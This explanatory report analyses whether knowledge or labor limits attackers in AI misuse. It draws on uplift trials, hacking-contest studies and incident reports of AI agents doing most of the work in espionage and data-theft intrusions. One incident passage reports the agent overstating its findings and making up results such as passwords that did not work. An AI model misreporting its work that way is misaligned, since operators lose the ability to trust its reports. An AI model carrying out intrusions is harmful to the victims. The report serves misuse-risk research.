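# What Limits Attackers: Knowledge or Labor in Cyber, Biological, Chemical and Fraud Misuse

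## What does it mean for knowledge or labor to be the binding constraint?

The misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is its deliberate use to cause harm, for example to break into computer networks, defraud people, or make biological or chemical weapons. Few of the people who would like to do these things succeed. Some don't know how, while others know how but don't have enough hours of skilled labor to do it. It matters which shortage is holding them back, because AI can provide knowledge by explaining things and labor by doing the work, and a defense that stops AI from explaining how to cause harm may not stop it from doing the work.

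Two hypothetical attackers want to steal a company's customer records. One is a novice, with little or no training in the field, who has a free summer but no idea how the company's network works. More free time would do little for him because he would not recognize a weakness if he saw one. The other is a trained intruder who usually succeeds, but each attempt takes her a full working week and she has a job. She would gain a great deal from a team of assistants and almost nothing from a better manual.

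The binding constraint is the shortage whose easing would most increase the harm an attacker is expected to cause. It is knowledge for a novice and labor for a trained intruder. Because it depends on the attacker and what they are attempting, a whole category such as cybercrime or bioterrorism need not have a single binding constraint.

### Knowledge, labor and the other things attackers lack

Explicit knowledge is understanding that people can pass on in words. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice or by working beside others, but struggle to pass on in words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that assessments of AI and bioweapons overrate explicit knowledge and underrate tacit knowledge.

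Labor is the hours of competent work needed to carry out a plan, whoever or whatever does the work. Because the work must be competent, labor can't be cleanly separated from knowledge. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, note that finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months. Those months are labor, but only someone with the necessary knowledge can do the work.

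Attackers can also use other people's knowledge without acquiring it themselves. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* describes "script kiddies", who ran other people's attack software with little understanding of what it did. As such tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew without the newcomers having to learn how to write them.

An AI model can act as a chatbot, which answers questions while the person does the work, or as an agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task itself with little supervision. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many add a classifier, a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks prohibited content. Both safeguards are harder to apply because much of biology, chemistry and computer security is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses.

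Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the internet and other existing tools alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) measures it as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means that AI added nothing. If people succeed only with AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that AI has made an incapable person capable. The ratio doesn't show how high the success rates are. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% is a tenfold uplift, and so is going from 5% to 50%.

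An attacker who has enough knowledge and labor may still lack materials, money, access to victims, or a means of delivering the harm. Fear of arrest deters some people, and most have no intent to cause harm. These limits differ greatly between domains. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* contrasts nuclear weapons, which only state-like actors could build even with perfect knowledge, with a flaw in banking software that a single person could exploit. The limits also differ between attackers within a domain, so biological information that is dangerous in the hands of a rogue state can be harmless if held by a would-be terrorist who lacks everything else.

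Writers disagree about how much a lack of intent limits attacks. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation, since wanting to cause mass harm takes no specialized knowledge. But such motivation could still be rare. By contrast, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds a risk model in which many people already have the relevant laboratory skill, but only a minute fraction of them would try to misuse it in any given year. If that is right, capability and intent both restrain attacks, and a rise in the number of capable people still raises the risk because any of them might be one of the rare few with malicious intent.

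### A simple model of success

A short formula helps in comparing shortages. Suppose that an attack has several stages and that all of them must go right. Then:

expected successes = (hours available ÷ hours per attempt) × (chance of stage 1 × chance of stage 2 × … × chance of the last stage)

The fraction is the number of attempts, which depends on labor. Know-how mainly affects the product, which is the chance that any one attempt completes every step.

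In an example with invented numbers, an attacker somewhere between the novice and the trained intruder has 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, and each attempt takes 40. He has a 90% chance of passing each of two of the four stages, a 50% chance of passing another, and a 5% chance of passing the hardest. He can make 50 attempts, each with about a 2% chance of success, so he can expect about one success.

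| Change to the starting case | Attempts | Chance per attempt | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| Weakest stage rises from 0.05 to 0.5 | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Hours per attempt fall from 40 to 4 | 500 | 2.0% | 10 |
| Both of these changes | 500 | 20% | 101 |
| The 0.5 stage becomes certain | 50 | 4.1% | 2.0 |
| One of the 0.9 stages becomes certain | 50 | 2.3% | 1.1 |

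A tenfold gain in know-how at the weakest stage has the same effect here as a tenfold saving in hours, so the arithmetic alone cannot establish whether knowledge or labor is the binding constraint. That depends on how much each factor can still improve and which of them AI can improve.

The success rate of a stage that works with probability *p* can rise by a factor of at most 1/*p*, which is 20 for the weakest stage, 2 for the middling one, and 1.11 for a stage that already works nine times in ten. An AI model could therefore give excellent help with something attackers already do well and hardly change the outcome. Testing that stage alone would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

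The formula puts no such ceiling on the gain from cutting hours, which could fall from 40 to 4 and then to less than one. Outside the formula, attackers are limited when they run out of victims or money, when defenders recognize the pattern after repeated attempts, or when the police step in. Where attempts cost little and those outside limits are loose, as with a message that costs nothing to resend, cutting hours tenfold increases harm almost tenfold.

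It also matters whether harms add up. With 50 attempts at 2% each, the attacker can expect one success on average and has about a 64% chance of at least one. Increasing either the number of attempts or the success rate tenfold raises the average to ten and makes at least one success nearly certain. An extortionist gains from every success because each victim is another ransom, but someone seeking a single catastrophe gains little after the first.

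Now suppose the attacker can try a large project only once, because he lacks the materials for a second attempt or the first will expose him. The fraction is then fixed at one. Working ten times faster lets him finish sooner but leaves his chance of success at 2%, whereas fixing the weakest stage raises it to 20%, so know-how matters more. Labor can still be the binding constraint if he has too little of it to complete even one attempt, a case the formula obscures by allowing fractions of an attempt. If the project needs 20,000 competent hours and he has 2,000, a tenfold saving in labor takes him from no completed attempt to one.

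### Chains, weak links and fixed proportions

Economics has an established precedent for multiplying the chances of separate stages. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) takes its name from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer modeled a firm's output as the product of how well workers perform each of *n* tasks, scaled by the number of tasks and the capital in use. Within one production chain, quantity cannot replace quality, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. A firm can, however, repeat the whole chain as many times as it likes. The formula for attackers has the same form, with quality inside the product and repetition in the fraction in front. Kremer was explaining wages and the wealth of nations, so applying his model to crime is an analogy,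 but two of his results apply well to attackers.

Help with one hard step in such a chain adds most to the chances of people who can already manage the other steps. Raising the weakest stage's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.5 lifts the imagined attacker's chance per attempt by 18 percentage points. For a novice whose other three stages each work only three times in ten, the same improvement adds 1.2 points, a fifteenth as much. Both attackers' chances rise tenfold, which is another reason to be wary of ratios.

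Kremer also considered production in sequence, where workers can spot a spoiled item and stop working on it. Mistakes at the end then waste the most work. Suppose each of the attacker's four stages takes ten hours and he abandons an attempt as soon as a stage fails. If the weak stage comes last, an average attempt takes about 31 hours and he averages 1.3 successes a year. If it comes first, an average attempt takes about 11 hours and he averages 3.6. An equally difficult obstacle therefore protects the victim better late in the chain than early, at least against an attacker who is short of hours.

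Despite Kremer's assumption, more labor can sometimes make up for lower quality. An attacker who can see that a stage has failed and retry only that stage has slightly better than even odds of completing it within fourteen tries, even if his lack of knowledge leaves each try with only a 5% chance of success. This works where failures are quick, visible and harmless to the attacker, which is more often true of software than of laboratory work.

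*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) applied the same reasoning to biological attacks, describing a release as a chain of independent steps. An actor's chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson found that a powerful actor would still be the likely culprit if a release occurred, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls.

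Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing each step, and one strong actor has a 90% chance. With five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.01 for the weak actors combined and 0.59 for the strong one. With three steps the figures are 1 and 0.73, and with two steps they are 10 and 0.81. Removing three of the five steps therefore makes a successful attack more likely to come from one of the weak actors than from the strong one. A tool that lets people skip steps could thus change who is dangerous more than a tool that makes every step slightly easier. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step limits success the most.

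That last finding is close to a different model, which economists call fixed proportions. Inputs must be combined in a set ratio, so the one that runs out first limits output. Suppose an attack needs one hour of specialist work for every ten hours of routine work, and a gang has 50 specialist hours and 2,000 routine hours. The gang can use only 500 of its routine hours, so adding more would not increase its output. Doubling the specialist hours would double output, and the gains would continue up to 200 specialist hours, when routine labor becomes the scarce input.

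When factors multiply, by contrast, improving any of them helps at least a little, and improvements compound. An attacker who improves several at once gets the 101 successes of the worked example, and a defense at one stage lowers the total without capping it. If proportions are fixed, defenders can control one scarce input and ignore the rest. Real attacks combine both patterns. Materials tend to behave like fixed-proportion inputs, since no amount of skill replaces a missing ingredient, while skill and persistence behave more like factors that multiply.

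The binding constraint can move in both pictures. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, from SaferAI, a research organization that models AI risk, reports such a shift in a scenario of ransomware against a small company. According to expert estimates, the ranking of the stages where attackers most often fail changes when they have the AI of late 2025 rather than no AI. What stopped attackers in 2023 is therefore only a partial guide to what stops them now.

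When SaferAI multiplies its factors, it treats them as independent and holds defenses constant, and it acknowledges that both are simplifications. A reader commented on the same post that attacks may become far more numerous once they become profitable. In that case, a better chance of success also leads to more attempts, and multiplying separately estimated factors will understate the change.

### More attackers, or more harm from each

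The arithmetic so far covers a single attacker, but total harm also depends on how many attackers there are. AI could increase total harm by making more people able to attack, which Rodriguez and colleagues call "capability uplift", or by increasing the scale and speed at which existing attackers work, which they call "throughput uplift".

The two effects can differ greatly in size. If 100 competent criminals each succeed once a year, an AI model that makes 900 novices barely capable, at one success per ten people a year, adds 90 successes. A model that gives nobody new knowledge but lets the original 100 work ten times as fast adds 900. In a domain where a single success is a disaster and only a handful of people are competent, the 900 novices are the greater worry.

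Quantitative models of misuse include this distinction. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They also separate "target uplift", the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims, which raises harm without more attackers or attempts. Across nine cyber scenarios, they found that no single factor stood out and that AI seemed to help with both "quantity" and "quality". This evidence is modest because human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario, while language models simulating experts estimated it for the others.

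Righetti's model of a lone attacker trying to start an epidemic also multiplies a series of factors, but different ones: the number of people of a given type, the share with the technical ability, the share whom defenses or police would not stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. It has no term for attempts per attacker. Murray and colleagues needed one because a ransomware gang attacks repeatedly, whereas in Righetti's scenario the frequency of attacks depends on how many people try at all. The choice of factors reflects a judgment about labor, because hours saved can directly add attempts in the cyber model but can matter only indirectly in the epidemic model, through who is able or willing to try.

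### Why an agent blurs the question

A chatbot supplies explicit knowledge and may save some hours of searching, but the person still does the work, so knowledge and labor stay fairly distinct. If a novice with a chatbot succeeds where a novice with a search engine fails, the obstacle was probably a lack of knowledge.

An AI agent supplies both knowledge and labor. It works out what to do and then does it, so in one session it can make each stage more likely to succeed and reduce the hours the person spends. We can therefore no longer tell from a novice's success which of the two he had lacked. He may finish without having learned anything, as script kiddies did, although their tools did only what the programmers had foreseen.

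Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, reported a case of this kind, in which a criminal used its coding agent in a data-theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations. In the full report, Anthropic describes AI as "both a technical consultant and active operator", doing work that would otherwise have required a team. A team supplies both specialist knowledge and labor, so replacing a team does not show which was scarce. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), has the same ambiguity. It concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals, but adds that a year earlier the campaigns it describes would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge.

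Whether knowledge or labor is the constraint can also depend on whose shortage is being considered. Anthropic found North Korean operatives using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies. Such workers had previously needed years of training, and Anthropic thinks the regime's limited capacity to train them was a major bottleneck that AI has removed. The individual operatives lacked knowledge, since they could not write basic code unaided. The regime already had people with that knowledge but wanted more of them, so it was short of skilled labor. An organization with money can often turn one problem into the other by hiring.

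The blurring has limits because an agent works through software. Intrusion and online fraud take place largely in software, but an agent cannot handle glassware or carry a package unless someone connects it to equipment that can. In biology and chemistry, a person must therefore still do much of the labor and have the tacit skill it requires.

### What trials, incident reports and forecasts can reveal

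An uplift trial gives AI to one randomly chosen group and withholds it from another. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups shows the AI's effect more cleanly than any other kind of evidence can. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the AI on its own. If it does as well alone as with a person, the person's judgment contributed little, and the result mainly reflects the agent's labor. A trial can better separate a shortage of knowledge from a shortage of labor by comparing novices who have a chatbot with novices who have an agent, and by giving some of them more time.

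Trials give this clarity only on narrow questions. For ethical and legal reasons, researchers must use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on a stand-in does not always predict performance on the real task. Most trials also cover only one or two stages of a chain. In the multiplicative model, a tenfold gain at one stage makes overall success ten times as likely, but the chance may still be negligible, and the trial did not measure the other stages that determine it. A small trial may also find "no significant difference" only because it had too few participants to detect one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. That is weaker evidence of danger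 than a demonstration that the models provide such help.

Incident reports cover real attackers, who have real motives and face every stage of an attack, including those that trials leave out. The reports can show what an attacker delegated to AI and where he got stuck. But nobody can observe what the same attacker would have done without AI, so any statement about uplift in an incident report is an analyst's estimate. The cases are also a selected sample. A company sees only the misuse of its own models that it catches, and Anthropic says the cases it published in 2026 were the most notable and novel ones, not typical ones. It is also hard to use incidents to distinguish new attackers from existing ones who have become more active. Anthropic's investigators report that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, which removes one of the clues they would have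 used.

For events that have rarely or never happened, there may be no incidents to count. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that the barriers to biological attack are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them. For such events, researchers turn to expert elicitation, a structured survey that converts specialists' judgments into probabilities. Only forecasts of this kind try to estimate and multiply all the factors, from the number of people who might try to the number who might die, and readers can see which factor a disagreement is about. But the inputs are still opinions, and SaferAI concedes that people find it hard to judge quantities such as the success rate of one attack step at a given level of AI capability. It also had not yet checked its models against real incidents.

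## Does AI advice make a novice a capable hacker, or must AI do the work?

Computer intrusion is well suited to uplift trials because researchers can build a vulnerable network and ask people to break into it. Many of these trials use capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants prove they have broken in by retrieving text hidden in the target.

### Novices with a chatbot

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on an uplift trial of people below expert level. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the research institution RAND to run it. The 157 participants, some novices and others more technical, took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude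 Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains of differing difficulty, each from the first step to a complete break-in.

AI access made little measurable difference to whether participants completed a whole chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but most of the trial's uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

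Those estimates are too imprecise to show that advice is useless. Suppose that 12 of 40 novices finished without AI and 19 of 40 finished with it. These numbers are invented, but the gap is close to the one RAND found. The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 39, so the data would fit both no benefit and a large one. The harder chains are even less informative about small gains. Even if a chatbot had doubled a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, probably nobody in the trial would have finished.

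Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. If AI let some weaker novices finish challenges they would otherwise have failed, their slow times would make the speedup for novices look smaller than it was.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI helped people get started, and contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve their performance throughout. They attribute it to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. Skill at the first stage adds little to the chance of completing a chain if a later stage still almost always fails, whereas motivation leads a novice who would have given up to put in more hours. Refusals also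 slowed down half of the participants with AI.

### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026, a month after publishing the trial, RAND reported a very different result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total model fees. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process stalled. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now carry out complex tasks that had defeated novices and fairly technical users working with 2025 chatbots.

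The novices failed when AI advised them, but an AI agent solved the challenges when it did the work itself. The retest suggests that the person giving the instructions no longer needs to have the knowledge. It doesn't show that the novices had been short of labor rather than knowledge. They had eight hours and the agent needed less than one, so a lack of time alone can't explain their failure. They couldn't use those hours competently, in large part because they did not know what to do, and the agent supplied that knowledge along with the work.

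In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko and Islam (2026) re-analyzed 180 runs of an agent on capture-the-flag challenges. The agent had one of four amounts of written guidance in each run, from about 600 to 36,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Adding guidance barely helped. They attribute this to the fast, precise feedback from the agent's tools, which let it correct its own mistakes. If so, an agent can make up for some missing explicit knowledge through trial and error, which is a use of labor. The extra guidance may also have been redundant because of knowledge already in the model.

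RAND's retest also used newer models, reflecting what was available in April 2026, while the trial's participants had the chatbots of August 2025. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete alone, with 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have roughly tripled in the eight months between the two sets of models. Newer chatbots might therefore have helped novices much more, even if the novices had still done all the work themselves.

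The retest also had no human control group. The researchers operating the agent knew that the challenges had solutions and could recognize a stalled process. A novice might have stopped too early or accepted a false report of success. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, studied an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent on such challenges, trying many approaches and spending little time on each. RAND's conclusion depends on that combination, but one student can't establish how much novices gain. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target. The reported times and costs may therefore be somewhat low for an attacker starting from nothing.

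Nobody was watching the targets for the intruder or trying to shut it out, and Sperisen and colleagues call for future tests with active defenders. More recent results have weakened a related objection, that agents succeed only when a test's designers have left them a route to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network on their own, although AISI had planted no attack path in it. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes the simulated company as a producer of sensitive commercial research.

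### How to separate advice from work

A better experiment would randomly assign novices to attack the same targets with the internet alone, with a chatbot, or with an agent that uses the same model as the chatbot. A fourth group would have the chatbot and much more time, perhaps 40 hours instead of 8. If novices did poorly with the internet alone but well with the agent, the two chatbot groups' results would help show what they had lacked.

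| Result for novices with the chatbot | Likely shortage |
|---|---|
| They do almost as well in 8 hours as novices with the agent | Explicit knowledge |
| They fail in 8 hours but succeed in 40 | Labor |
| They fail even in 40 hours | Skill that advice does not pass on |

People learn as they work, so the second result would be ambiguous unless researchers also tested what the novices knew before and after. Researchers could also run the agent alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. They could then repeat the experiment with trained hackers. If the hackers gained little from the chatbot but a lot from the agent, they probably lacked labor.

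*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) provides the closest existing comparison, from a 24-hour university contest with 17 newly written challenges. The researchers gave 41 of the 95 contestants a chat assistant based on three Claude models, and ran the same models as autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best agent solved 12 of the 17 and would have placed second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100.

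Tang and colleagues found that the contestants were often the bottleneck because they wrote poor prompts and left out information the model needed. Many pasted in the whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. When it suggested a command, they typically ran it and reported the result within about 23 seconds, and they almost never rejected a suggestion. An expert who reviewed the logs described such users as an interface between the AI and the computer. They added little judgment, and an agent could have done the same work faster.

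Skill at using AI could partly replace knowledge of hacking. Among contestants who rated themselves low in hacking expertise but high in AI expertise, 64% achieved intermediate to high scores. Of those who reported neither kind of expertise, 85% solved one challenge or none. One contestant with no experience in the field solved several challenges by asking the assistant for explanations and applying them, and later said that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask. That person was limited at least partly by a lack of explicit knowledge, some of which a chatbot could supply.

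The contest also shows that either a better model or a better way of using it could produce a large improvement, which matters because RAND changed two things at once. Agents using Sonnet 4.5 solved between 3 and 12 challenges, depending on the software that connected the model to its tools. With the best software, replacing Sonnet 4.5 with the weaker Haiku 3.5 cut the number from 12 to 3.

However, Tang and colleagues did not randomly assign people to conditions. The second-placed agent was also the best of twelve combinations of model and software, and each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another contest. The 17 teams that kept a person closely involved solved an average of 2.7 challenges, while teams that used agents solved an average of 5.5. There were only two agent teams, and they may have been more skilled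 to begin with.

Advice had a much clearer effect in a randomized study of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyze two programs, one with an AI assistant and one without. The assistant explained sections of code, suggested names for them and pointed out possible flaws. It raised the novices' comprehension rate by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained almost nothing from it and were sometimes misled.

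This is consistent with RAND's trial, because understanding a program is only one part of an intrusion, and a large gain there may leave the later stages as hard as before. The novices also had some relevant experience, since Basque and colleagues recruited people who had already used AI for reverse engineering. The comprehension rate is a person's score for understanding divided by the time taken, so a doubling could mean that novices understood twice as much or that they understood the same amount in half the time.

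Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, later gave the same two programs to nine models working alone. Three of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, scored within one point on a seven-point scale of the top human analysts on both programs. Weaker models did better when the researchers gave them the whole program instead of making them retrieve it piece by piece, so part of their difficulty was in searching rather than in understanding what they found. The researchers detected no significant change for the strongest models. The two studies cover advice and delegated work on identical tasks, but, like RAND, they used different generations of models.

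### When the user already knows how to hack

If novices lack knowledge and experts lack time, AI should mainly help weaker teams solve more challenges and stronger teams solve them faster. A three-day contest in November 2025 roughly fit this pattern. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. The company, which runs hacking contests and sells security training, ranked the two groups separately and compared teams at the same level.

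| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI-assisted ÷ human-only | Speed, AI-assisted ÷ human-only |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Among better teams, AI gave a smaller advantage in solving challenges but a larger one in speed. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI-assisted team. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box attributes this to weak supervision and unfamiliarity with the tools. RAND saw the opposite pattern, with novices gaining more speed than technical participants, but it tested chatbots rather than agents and the difference was not significant.

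Hack The Box did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the AI-assisted teams may have been better or more motivated from the start. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a later competition, held in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, but only 33 of the top 100 did. Strong teams seem to have adopted AI first, so their high rankings can't show how much it helped them.

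*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a randomized study, avoids this problem, at least for people with experience. The researchers recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired the testers by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an agent, Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to test the same simulated company network. The researchers also ran the agent alone for eight hours.

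| | Testers alone | Testers with the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 27 | 66 | 76 |

The agent alone found more weaknesses than the average tester in either group, but never got past the outer part of the network. Testers who worked with it got past that part more than four times as often as those without it. That is much stronger evidence of uplift than RAND found for chatbots, although a tester without AI had the best individual score, 158. The model fees came to about 5% of what the researchers paid participants.

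These results suggest that knowledge still mattered after an agent had taken over most of the labor. All 20 testers with the agent began by delegating the whole task to it, then intervened 1,131 times in total. In nearly half of those interventions, they told it what to do next. But the solo run is weak evidence that the agent needed this direction. Even if it had a 65% chance of reaching the internal network by itself, the same as the testers who used it, a single run would fail about a third of the time. A stronger model might also need less direction.

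The person directing the agent may have made the difference for two of the testers. Both were told by the agent that it had run out of options. One stopped there, while the other told it to keep looking, and it went on to reach the internal network. The second tester may have known from experience that the search was incomplete, but a stubborn novice could have given the same instruction without knowing why it might work. Yu and colleagues tested no novices and had no chatbot group, so they could not tell whether the agent's users needed expertise or only persistence.

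## What do real intrusions show about what attackers lacked?

Real attackers choose their own targets and face defenders who try to shut them out, which rarely happens in trials. Since November 2025, AI developers and security companies have published detailed accounts of intrusions in which AI agents did much of the work.

### A state espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them. Agents running on Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the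 main steps, such as the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of which data to keep.

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting stolen data, while a person spent five to twenty minutes. The midpoints for the first example are 150 minutes of AI work and 6 minutes of human attention, so one operator could in principle supervise 25 such attacks at once.

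The real number was probably lower because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which took time and required enough knowledge to recognize a false result.

The campaign is good evidence that agents can save skilled attackers labor. Anthropic calls the group well resourced and professionally coordinated, and the group's operators could already plan a campaign and build the system that ran the agents. They relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, so they don't seem to have needed rare knowledge from the AI. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale, but this campaign did not test that.

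How much harm the agents added depends on what the group would have achieved without them. If it could have attacked only five organizations by hand and would have broken into one, the agents multiplied its attempts and successes without improving its odds. If it would have broken into the same handful of organizations without the agents, they saved it effort but added little harm. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, cite a rebuttal that pointed to a high failure rate and expressed doubt that the efficiency gains made a significant difference. They also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major developments. Anthropic has mixed incentives. Misuse of its product is embarrassing, but the story also advertises what the product can do, and the company used it to recommend AI for defense.

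### What 832 banned accounts had in common

A larger sample gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

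Successful attacks did not necessarily rise at the same rate. Guru and colleagues added the three parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so that someone who had built working malware would still score highly even without a known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack was to succeed. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Most of the change seems to have been from low to medium risk. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which uses eleven months of Anthropic's data, fewer than 1% of 793 attackers rate as high or critical risk.

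The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. If AI supplied only labor, we would expect skilled people to pose much more risk than unskilled ones, because they would know how to use the extra help. The weak correlation therefore suggests that AI is also making up for missing knowledge.

There are other possible explanations, though. Part of the remaining score reflects how much the model contributed. Unskilled people may need more help from it, which would weaken the correlation even if skilled attackers did more damage. The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activities it could describe in detail, so the sample may leave out the most careful experts. Without a comparable figure from before AI, we can't tell whether the link between skill and risk has weakened.

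Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools or other capabilities, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. Lack of an agent doesn't explain the difference, since 80% of the attackers used Claude Code. An attacker can take time preparing tools and fix mistakes before anyone notices, whereas working inside a live network requires decisions about unfamiliar systems. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole sample.

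This pattern had begun to change by the second half of the year, when more people with low or moderate skill used Claude during live operations. If that continues, attackers will hand Claude the part of the job that has depended most on experience.

The Chinese espionage group scored 100, the maximum, although dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many techniques. The group stood out because it linked its techniques into a largely autonomous operation. Building such a system takes skill, but other attackers may not have to build their own. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that freely available software now reproduces much of what the group built, and that several later attackers used this software.

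### A Russian spy operation and a criminal group

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage operation against governments, embassies and defense companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Microsoft had described some of the same activity in July, so Anthropic is not the only source for this case.

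Another case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They worked separately, with their own tools, but followed a similar plan.

| | Russian espionage operation | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Pursued more than 20 organizations and took hundreds of gigabytes of data | Took data on about 200 organizations through one software supplier |
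| Speed | Replaced tools automatically after defenders detected them | Went from a first foothold to full control of one victim's cloud systems in about three hours |
| Work done by AI | Built tools, researched targets, ran parts of the break-ins and organized stolen data | Did nearly all the work in a 34-hour theft of access credentials from more than 40 companies |
| Work done by people | Chose each target and adjusted the agents' instructions | Set broad goals and made money from the results |

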